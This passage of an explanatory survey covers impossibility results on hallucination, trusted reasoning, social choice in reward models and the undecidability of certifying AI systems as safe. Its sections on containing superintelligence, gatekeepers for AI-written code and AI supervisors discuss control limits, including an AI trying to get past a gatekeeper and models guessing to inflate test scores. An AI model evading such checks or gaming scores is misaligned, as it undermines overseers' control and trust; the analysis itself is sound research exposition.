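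The results also depend on whether the generator must be stable, meaning that its set of possible outputs, including strings the opponent has already listed, eventually stops changing. In the example with one missing number, the generator described above is not stable if nothing is missing, because the number it leaves out keeps changing. No stable generator can have approximate breadth in this example. The opponent can wait until the generator offers some unlisted number, list other numbers until the generator drops that one, then list it and repeat the process with another. The generator must change its set each time. If one error is acceptable, a stable generator can succeed by always offering all positive integers.

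A stable generator that makes no errors can achieve approximate breadth only for identifiable collections. For some collections that meet the weak condition, such a generator cannot even cover infinitely many true strings. Kalavasis and colleagues connect stability with common training practices, such as stopping early or making ever smaller adjustments.

### What false examples add

All these impossibilities assume that the learner sees only true strings. Gold had already shown that every countable collection becomes identifiable if the learner also sees false strings labelled as false, and exact breadth then becomes possible too. In the integer example, the learner can assume that all integers are true until it sees a single false one. It then takes the smallest true number it has seen as the boundary.

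Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training from human feedback, which can supply such false examples. The comparison is only partial, because in Gold's version every false string eventually appears with a correct label, while human raters judge a limited number of outputs and sometimes make mistakes. The learner needed only one label in the integer example but may need many more for other collections.

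### Allowing errors at a steady rate

A practical system may be useful even if it never stops making errors, as long as they are rare. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang therefore limit the long-run share of steps at which the generator is wrong. The generator again outputs one string per step, and its breadth is the share of strings in the true language that it outputs before the opponent lists them.

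This measure is less strict. Panigrahi and colleagues report an earlier result by Kleinberg and Wei that a generator can cover half of the true language with only finitely many errors, for every countable collection. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the opponent can list the other half first. The result is consistent with the impossibility of exact breadth, since the generator may still miss infinitely many strings, and these can all be of one kind. In the integer example, if the opponent lists mostly negative numbers, a generator can cover half of all integers without producing any negative ones.

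Panigrahi and colleagues had to use uncountable collections, which are too large to number, to find cases where the error rate matters. In one construction, errors are unavoidable because true strings come in batches. Once the first string from a batch of four appears, the other three must also be true, so the generator has a safe output for three steps. At the fourth step the batch is used up, and the next batch could be any of five. The opponent picks a batch that the generator has not guessed, so the generator is wrong a quarter of the time.

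Another collection shows that allowing more errors need not increase breadth. It consists of every set of positive integers that contains all the powers of two, starting from 2. A generator that names only powers of two is never wrong, but it covers a vanishing share of the language if the language contains many other numbers, since only 19 of the first million positive integers are powers of two. If the generator guesses any other number, the opponent leaves that number out of the true language and goes on to list the smallest numbers that neither side has named. Every such guess is therefore false, yet at least about a quarter of the other numbers still end up in the language. The generator's share of the language is zero even if it is allowed to be wrong every time.

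Panigrahi and colleagues extended this to every error rate above zero and every share up to one half. For each pair of values, there is a collection where a generator can achieve both, but cannot lower the error rate by giving up breadth or increase breadth by making more errors. The Pareto frontier in such a collection is therefore a single point. It remains an open question whether some collections allow more breadth at a higher error rate.

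### Guessing and abstaining

Some hallucinations have a different cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it always answers, it scores 64 on average and makes 36 errors. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 60 and makes none. The guessing model would rank higher on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and penalise errors accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance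 of being right is above 75%. The guessing model would then score −44 on average.

They also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. This builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise. Under certain assumptions, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the data grow. Calibration here compares how often the model produces a statement with how often it occurs in the true distribution. If 20% of facts appear only once, a well-calibrated model trained on a large dataset must hallucinate at least about 20% of the time. A model that abstains avoids the bound because its output deviates from the true distribution.

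Better grading can therefore reduce hallucination without making progress on the breadth problem. A model that answers only when it is sure can avoid errors, but it does not cover everything true. Changing the penalty for errors gives it no new information about which unfamiliar statements are true. In the integer example, a learner that has seen nothing below −5 knows equally little about −6 under any scoring rule.

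### How far the theorems apply to deployed models

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds even when training data is sampled at random rather than arranged to defeat the model. If a collection is not identifiable, then for any generator there is some distribution of true strings for which its chance of failing to achieve exact breadth does not shrink to zero. Without the breadth requirement, the chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of samples. The impossibility is still a worst-case result because it considers the distribution least favourable to the generator, and real text may be much more favourable.

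The assumption that languages are infinite is a more serious gap. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, and a learner could in principle wait until it had seen every true one. In practice it would never finish, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens.

The difficulty also appears in cases where the theorem allows success. Suppose there are only two candidate languages, all positive integers and the even ones. This collection is identifiable, but as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out for a similar pair, no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the language. After seeing a million even numbers, a learner must still either leave out the odd numbers or risk being wrong about them. A deployed model has seen only a finite amount of data, so its situation is closer to this one than to that of a learner in the limit.

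The theorems' definition of hallucination fits real models poorly because it counts any false string the generator could produce, however unlikely. Unless developers cut off unlikely tokens, a standard language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it can in principle produce every string. Such a model has full breadth but also infinitely many false strings, which puts it in the trivial column of the table. Users care about how often a model's output is false. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open the corresponding question of how much of the true language, weighted by probability, a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. The answer would be the Pareto frontier for this problem, and the existing theorems do not supply it for real text.

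A chatbot also does not need exact breadth to answer questions correctly, because one valid answer per question is enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their method to prompts, where the learner must complete a given beginning. From some point on, the learner gives a valid completion every time, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt. The conflict matters more for uses that need the whole range of valid outputs, such as listing every possible diagnosis or generating varied test cases for software.

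The game also assumes that every training example is true and that truth never changes. Real training text contains errors, and the theorems do not cover the mistakes a model makes by repeating them. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count such mistakes as hallucinations. But developers can give a model information that the learner in the game lacks, including corrections and access to reference works. The theorems give a reason to expect that more true text alone will not produce a model that covers everything true and nothing false, but they do not give a minimum hallucination rate for any deployed model.

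## Reasoning systems: accurate, trusted and as able as people

A language model can avoid false answers by abstaining when it is unsure, but then it answers fewer questions. Reasoning systems face a similar tradeoff even with all the relevant information and unlimited time. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no such system can be accurate, trusted and as able as people at once, under strict definitions of all three. The paper was published in 2026 in the proceedings of FORC, a conference on responsible computing.

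In their setup, a system receives an instance of a task, such as a program to check, and either answers or abstains. They define the three properties as follows:

- Accurate: every answer the system gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- Trusted: some group of people assume that the system is accurate. Their reason may be a proof, a record of tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
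- Human-level: whenever a person can solve an instance and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that a system can have at most two of these properties. A system that always abstains is accurate, and everyone can safely trust it, but it solves nothing. A system that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin counts as human-level, because it has some chance of answering each one correctly. Careless people might trust it, but it is not accurate.

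### The halting problem

The proof adapts Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. A program still running after a million steps may stop at the next step or never. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program and input.

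If such a checker existed, someone could write a program G that reads another program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no method always finishes with the right answer.

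In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. He proved what is now called Rice's theorem, that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a program deletes no files, and we add an instruction at the end that deletes one. The new program deletes a file exactly when the original stops, so a perfect check for file deletion would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

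A checker that may abstain avoids the contradiction in Turing's proof by declining to answer about G. Panigrahy and Sharan show what it loses by abstaining.

### The proof and the role of trust

Panigrahy and Sharan call a program well-behaved if it stops on every input. A system, A, examines programs and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and uses no randomness. The hard instance is a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A gives any other answer.

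1. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A gives one of the other answers, the program stops. It is therefore well-behaved.
3. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A must answer "don't know".
4. People who assume that A is accurate can follow steps 1 and 2 and prove that the program is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer, so it is not human-level.

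Only step 4 relies on trust. Without it, steps 1 and 2 prove only that the program is well-behaved if A is accurate. A might be able to prove that conditional statement too, but only people who trust A can go on to conclude that the program is well-behaved.

In this simple version, people would not need to trust A, because they could run the program and see it stop. The full proof uses a new program that has to stop on infinitely many inputs. Each input consists of a program P and a step-by-step record of A examining P. If the record is not genuine, or does not end with "well-behaved", the new program stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result.

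If A is accurate, P stops whenever A has labelled it well-behaved, so the new program stops on every input. Running the program can't confirm this for all inputs, so people have to reason from A's accuracy. But an accurate A can never label the new program well-behaved. If it did, someone could give the program its own code and the record of that answer. The program would then have to return its own result with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible. This version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish.

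The proof also shows how a system could be accurate and human-level without being trusted. Suppose A searches every proof from the axioms mathematicians accept. If the axioms are true, A is accurate and can prove whatever mathematicians can prove from them. If the mathematicians also assume that A is accurate, that assumption is an extra axiom, and it lets them prove something that A cannot. Developers could add this axiom to A, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the result would be a new system with its own hard instance.

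### Planning, graphs and calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning, which means finding a sequence of moves from a starting position to a goal or proving that there is none. Running a program is a planning problem in which the positions are the program's states, the moves are its steps, and the goal is to stop. They construct a program that stops only if A answers that it will not. An accurate A has to abstain, but people who trust A can give a short proof that the goal is unreachable.

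Finite problems are decidable in principle, but an accurate, trusted system can still be slower than people at solving them. Graph reachability means finding out whether a chain of links leads from one point to another. A short program can describe an enormous graph by generating its links. For any size T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a graph on which an accurate system must either work for nearly T steps or abstain. People who trust the system have a proof whose length does not depend on T. With a trillion points, the system needs about a trillion steps to answer, but the proof is no longer than it would be for a smaller graph.

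They also relax accuracy to a form of calibration, in which the system may be unsure whether a program stops, but its chance of answering "stops" must be within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of stopping. As before, the system may always abstain. The hard instance is a program that runs the system on its own code many times to estimate how often the system answers "stops". If the estimate is above half, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops.

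The program stops at most 1% of the time if the system answers "stops" 80% of the time, and at least 99% of the time if the system answers "stops" 30% of the time. Both errors are far larger than 25 points. A calibrated system can therefore never answer "stops", even though the program then stops with a probability of at least 99%. This kind of calibration must hold for every program. The usual definition averages over many claims, so a system could be well calibrated under it and still be wrong about this program.

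### What the theorem does not rule out

Every hard instance in these proofs contains the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs calling the system may become plausible as AI becomes more general. A developer might well ask a coding agent to check software that uses the same agent, but such software would rarely be written to get the agent's verdict on itself and then do the opposite.

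The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a system that misses a single instance fails. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with a chess comparison, arguing that if most players could easily solve certain positions and an AI system could not, it would lack part of human ability. But a chess position is the same problem for every player, while the program in the proof is designed to defeat one particular system, A. A different AI system that assumes A is accurate could solve it as easily as a person. If a person's reasoning could be written as a program, an infallible person whom colleagues trusted would fail the test too. The theorem therefore shows a difference between what a system can solve and what those who trust it can solve, whether they are people or machines.

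Panigrahy and Sharan say that all three goals may be compatible under looser definitions. If a human-level system only had to match people on 99.99% of the problems they face, failing on the contrived program would hardly matter. The proof also fails if people trust A only to be nearly always right. They then cannot prove that the program stops, because A's answer about it might be one of the rare mistakes.

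The argument resembles one by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that such a statement is true, so the human mind can do something that no machine can. A core objection is that people can see that the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and they cannot be certain even that their own reasoning is sound.

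Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by explicitly assuming that the system is accurate. They prove only that people who correctly make this assumption can solve a problem that the system cannot, not that people reason better than machines or that no machine can match human reasoning.

### Certifying a general system as safe

Panigrahy and Sharan apply the same methods to safety, taking "safe" to mean never entering certain harmful states. They prove that a system for checking safety cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once if it always finishes and does not enter those states itself.

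Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, had earlier drawn a much broader conclusion, that containing a superintelligence is impossible. They consider a control method that stops a superintelligent machine when it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a method must predict harm. Suppose a program first runs a harmless calculation in isolation and then performs a harmful action. It causes harm only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect predictor of harm would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. They published the argument in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

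The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputed this conclusion in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, no method can check every program, but engineers have proved particular programs correct, including an operating system. CSER adds that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, and that even a system more capable than people at every task they routinely face would not need to run them. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions because a machine that works on problems like epidemics and climate change must deal with the whole world. That is a reason to expect verification to be difficult, but not one that follows from the halting problem.

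If a system rewrites its own code, a proof about the present version may not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, treats self-modification as a rule that turns each version into the next. It considers rules whose effect depends only on how a system behaves and which make at least one safe system unsafe. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because the rule preserves the status of some systems and changes that of others, so preservation is a non-trivial property of behaviour.

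The theorem rules out a single certification method that works for every system, but not a proof that a particular system will always be safe. It therefore does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which would no longer be general. Suppose a system is safe if it always answers and never answers 0. Each update adds 1 to all its answers, unless it answers 1 to a certain test question, in which case the update makes it answer 0 to everything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it makes a system that always answers 1 unsafe. But a system that starts by answering 5 to everything will answer 6 after the first update, then 7, then 8. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

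The preprint also argues that adding an AI supervisor does not help, because a supervisor as general as the system it checks would itself be impossible to certify, and a weaker one could examine only part of the system's behaviour. The argument about weaker supervisors assumes they judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, but a supervisor that reads the code can sometimes prove what will happen on every input. CSER gives the trivial example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

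### Checking particular programs and restricted designs

In Pérez-Acle's unreviewed preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. If programs must never perform a forbidden operation, every unsafe program has a certificate, namely the step at which it performs one. But no sound set of certification rules can provide certificates for all safe programs.

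Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. Certification is harder still for a rule that a program must eventually answer every request. No set of certificates can cover all the programs that comply, or all those that do not, because a finite record cannot show that every future request will get an answer, or that an unanswered one never will.

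A time limit makes these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But for some programs, a gatekeeper that is always right needs about as long as the limit itself, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper finishes early enough for the program to do this within the limit, the prediction is wrong.

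Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that such cases are rare among ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 64-step test missed only two programs in total and a 128-step test missed none. However, of eight gatekeepers each tested on programs designed to defeat it, only the one that ran the program for the full time limit was ever right. Results for random programs are also weak evidence about the code that a capable AI system would write, especially if it were trying to get past the gatekeeper.

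A gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, as long as it refuses all unsafe ones and admits those people need, so it does not have to classify every program. For example, the eBPF verifier checks small programs that extend an operating system's kernel and admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program must come with a proof that the gatekeeper can check. Another option is to let any program run and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This would stop the program that Alfonseca and colleagues constructed, whether or not its calculation ever finished. But it works only if the monitor can recognise the operation, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a specified operation is not a model of harm. Harm to people may come from a series of actions that each look harmless.

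In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They therefore propose restricting the whole design, so that developers build systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and ensure that the system always stops. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in 2025. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes each fixed, finite system checkable but gives no guarantee covering every finite configuration that self-modification might produce. The objection counts against a promise to verify everything, but developers could also restrict which modifications the system may make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem on self-modification then need not apply, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

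Even a restricted system may take too much computation to check. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, but far too many to examine one by one. In the unreviewed position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with problem size. Großmann is sceptical that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

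Restrictions also exclude some safe behaviour, which matters when deciding what to ask of developers if no general proof is available. Pérez-Acle measured how much is excluded by classifying every possible machine of a simple kind with three to five internal states. A crude rule that rejected any machine containing the forbidden operation admitted no unsafe machines. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so a more careful check could have admitted all the safe ones.

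## One model for many people's values

A gatekeeper can check a program only against a stated rule, and people often disagree about what the rule should be. Developers face the same disagreement when they train a single model on many people's judgments. Theorems about voting and population ethics limit how well one ranking of outcomes can reflect those judgments. A more recent claim, that training from human feedback cannot be representative, tractable and robust at once, has much less proof.

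### A cycle in majority preferences

Suppose three annotators, the people who compare outputs for training, rank three answers to the same question.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever answer a model gives, two of the three annotators prefer the same other answer. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

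A reward model gives each answer a number, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. It therefore cannot reproduce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the majority preferences contain no cycles, some set of scores reproduces them.

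How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If three annotators rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. Liu and colleagues proved that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The chance that some answer beats every other falls towards zero. Their probability model lets some rankings be likelier than others, but each annotator's ranking is still a random draw. Real annotators often share reasons for their choices, such as preferring true answers to false ones, and the theorem does not measure how often their preferences form cycles.

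### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could do better, and listed conditions that a good one should meet. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any rankings people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
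- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting, for example, meets every condition except social ordering.

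A special case has a short proof. Suppose there are three voters and the method treats all voters alike and all options alike, which is a stronger requirement than having no dictator. By independence, the method must then handle every two-to-one split alike. If the majority's option always wins, the rankings in the table produce a cycle, and if the minority's option always wins, they produce the reverse cycle. The only other possibility is that every such split produces a tie. Suppose the voters' rankings are BAC, ABC and ACB. Two voters prefer A to B, so A and B tie, and two prefer B to C, so B and C tie. A and C must then tie too, which violates unanimity because all three voters prefer A to C.

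### What reward models give up

A reward model fitted to several annotators' comparisons combines their preferences, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that every design must therefore give up one of the theorem's conditions, and that developers usually leave this choice implicit.

The standard design gives up independence. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. The scores fit best when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it might face, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the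 scores rank answers by how often they actually win. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting method, produces. In the cycle above, each answer wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score.

To see how independence fails, suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y. With only these two answers, X gets the higher score. Now add a copy of Y with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below Y. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. But Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and 100% with the copy, an average of 70%. Y therefore overtakes X, although nobody has changed their mind about the two. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

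A reward model can also violate unanimity, because it computes every score from the same parameters. Suppose the score can only rise or fall in proportion to an answer's length. Everyone prefers a 100-word answer to the same answer padded to 110 words, but nine in ten prefer a 1,000-word answer to both. The best-fitting score rises with length, so it ranks the padded answer above the original. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such failures can occur with any of the usual training losses when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that these methods can also contradict majority preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle.

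Developers can choose a different compromise. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training losses that correspond to other voting rules and shows which conditions each one meets. These losses make the choice of compromise explicit, but Arrow's theorem still applies to all of them.

### When Arrow's theorem does not apply

If people's preferences have enough structure, a method does not need to handle every possible set of rankings. Suppose answers differ only in how formal they are, and each annotator likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters who all have preferences like this, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. Questions that involve several values at once are less likely to have this structure.

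Another way out is to collect more than rankings. Suppose two annotators rate A at 6 and B at 5, while a third rates A at 0 and B at 10. A majority prefers A, but B has the higher total, 20 against 12. Adding up ratings never produces a cycle, and how two options compare depends only on their ratings. Arrow excluded such methods because he thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring strength does not remove the impossibility unless the measurements are comparable between people. If the third annotator just likes extreme numbers, the total means little. Taking the median of grades such as "good" and "poor" avoids having to measure strength, but people must still mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

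The comparisons that developers usually collect do not directly show how strongly people prefer one option to another. An even split could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under certain assumptions about people's preferences.

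Developers can also do without a collective ranking of answers by using Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, as often as possible, to those of the strongest competing model. In the three-annotator cycle, the ideal model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so the same question gets different answers. This method protects minorities only when there is no overall winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer to every alternative, the ideal model always gives that answer, whatever the other 49% think.

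### Eckersley's argument against a fixed objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepts that Arrow's theorem may not bind AI systems. He relies instead on population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. The simplest theorem he presents, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four requirements:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
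- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make an outcome worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a well-off group exists alongside a sufficiently large group of worse-off people, giving everyone the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two, is at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: of two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the other is better.

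No complete ranking of outcomes meets all of these conditions. Suppose a million people have a welfare of 100, and this is the population that the quality requirement describes. Raising their welfare to 101 and adding an enormous number of people with a welfare of 1 is no worse, by dominance addition. Then giving everyone a welfare of 2 is no worse, by inequality aversion, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone to 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. The last population is therefore better than the first. But a welfare of 3 is very low, so by the quality requirement the first is at least as good as the last.

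Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate medical resources, should not use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Learning the objective from people does not help if the result is still a complete ranking. He proposes leaving some comparisons undecided or giving them probabilities. If comparisons are left undecided, at least two of the cycle's four steps must be, because any three settle the fourth. If comparisons are given probabilities, the four chances of violating a requirement add up to at least 100%, because every complete ranking violates at least one. At least one of those chances must therefore be 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, the highest chance of violation is at least 1/n.

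One reply is to reject one of the theorem's requirements. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Dropping the quality requirement makes a fixed objective, such as maximising total welfare, possible again. Eckersley answers that adopting any such position would be irresponsible while people remain so uncertain and divided, but this answer relies on a political judgment that does not follow from the theorem.

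A system with an uncertain objective must still act, just as a hospital that cannot rank two uses of its budget must choose one or leave the money unspent. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking people and choosing at random, and he admits that none is ideal. His argument gives a good reason to refer such decisions to people, but it does not show that an uncertain objective improves a system's decisions when nobody is available to ask.

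### The claimed trilemma

Arrow's and Arrhenius's theorems concern the logic of combining values. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a workshop paper, argue that cost creates a further conflict. According to their "alignment trilemma", no system trained from human feedback can have all three of these properties:

- Representative: the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the true average across the population.
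- Tractable: the number of samples and operations grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision.
- Robust: under a perturbation, such as corrupted data, an attack or a change in circumstances, the average value stays above a minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

They claim that achieving both the first and third properties for a global population, with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, takes at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. With 50 dimensions, that is about 10¹⁵ operations, and each further dimension doubles the number.

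They describe what developers lose by choosing any two of representativeness, tractability and robustness. Current practice, in their view, is tractable and partly robust but not representative, because it uses roughly a thousand annotators from similar backgrounds and favours judgments on which those annotators agree. Collecting feedback from many groups would make a system more representative while keeping it tractable, but they say robustness could collapse if an attacker corrupted about 5% of the annotations. Optimising for everyone's values under the worst possible perturbation could make a system both representative and robust, but would be intractable.

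The definition of representativeness is much weaker than the term suggests. Suppose 90% of people give a model's behaviour a value of 1 and 10% give it 0. If the system estimates the average as 0.9, its error is zero, so it is perfectly representative even though it does nothing for a tenth of the population. A model that everyone values at 0 would also qualify if the system estimated that value correctly.

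Estimating an average also does not become harder as the population grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of m independent samples on a scale from 0 to 1 differs from the population average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 18,400 samples are enough, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Testing a million candidate models at once would raise this only to about 87,500 people if each person rated every model. The samples must be drawn at random from the whole population, so annotators from one region are not enough. This is a practical difficulty, but it does not make the required number of samples grow exponentially.

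Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation requires 10 to 100 million samples, but they don't derive the figure. It would make sense under a stricter definition of representation, which required estimating the average separately for each group. With 1,000 groups and the same precision, that would take about 18 million samples. Collecting them would be expensive, but the cost would rise only in proportion to the number of groups.

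The exponential part must therefore come from robustness. If a context consists of d yes-or-no features, there are 2^d possible contexts, and checking each one would take exponential time. But Sahoo and colleagues' definition requires only that the system do well with high probability under a random perturbation. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, however many perturbations exist. Finding a system that passes may be much harder than checking one, but proving a lower bound would require showing that. When they calculate the computation required, they instead use the worst possible perturbation, which is a stricter requirement.

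The claim about corrupted annotations also does not follow from the definitions. If ratings run from 0 to 1, changing 5% of them can move their average by at most 0.05. An attacker could still do serious damage by targeting one type of question, because 5% of all ratings might be most of the ratings for that type.

Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the trilemma, but they give only an "informal" statement of it and no proof of the lower bound. They also give different versions of the bound. One grows in proportion to the population, while another divides by n, a symbol they later use for population size, so a larger population would make the task easier. In discussing limitations, they call the arguments "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty. The problems that motivate the trilemma, such as narrow annotator pools and models that favour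 majority opinions, do not depend on the missing proof.

### Ways out and what they give up

Sahoo and colleagues warn that developers could use the trilemma to excuse biased systems, and they propose relaxing its requirements. For instance, developers could test robustness against about a hundred realistic scenarios and give up guarantees for any others. Other proposals directly address people's disagreement over values.

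Developers can train several reward models, each for a different part of the population, and then let users choose between the resulting systems or show them several answers. This avoids forcing conflicting preferences into one ranking but requires enough data for each group. Halpern and colleagues note that adapting a model to each user may also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Training several reward models also does not settle questions that need a common answer, such as which requests the model should refuse from everyone.

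Another option is to keep one model but change its objective. MaxMin-RLHF, as Sahoo and colleagues describe it, models several groups of users and optimises for the worst-off group. Suppose one model gives 90% of people a satisfaction score of 0.9 and the rest 0.2, while another gives everyone 0.5. The first has a higher average, 0.83 against 0.5, but MaxMin-RLHF would choose the second, giving up average satisfaction to protect the minority. The outcome also depends on how developers define the groups, since a minority hidden inside a larger group gets no protection. Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing welfare between groups, which Arrow thought impossible.

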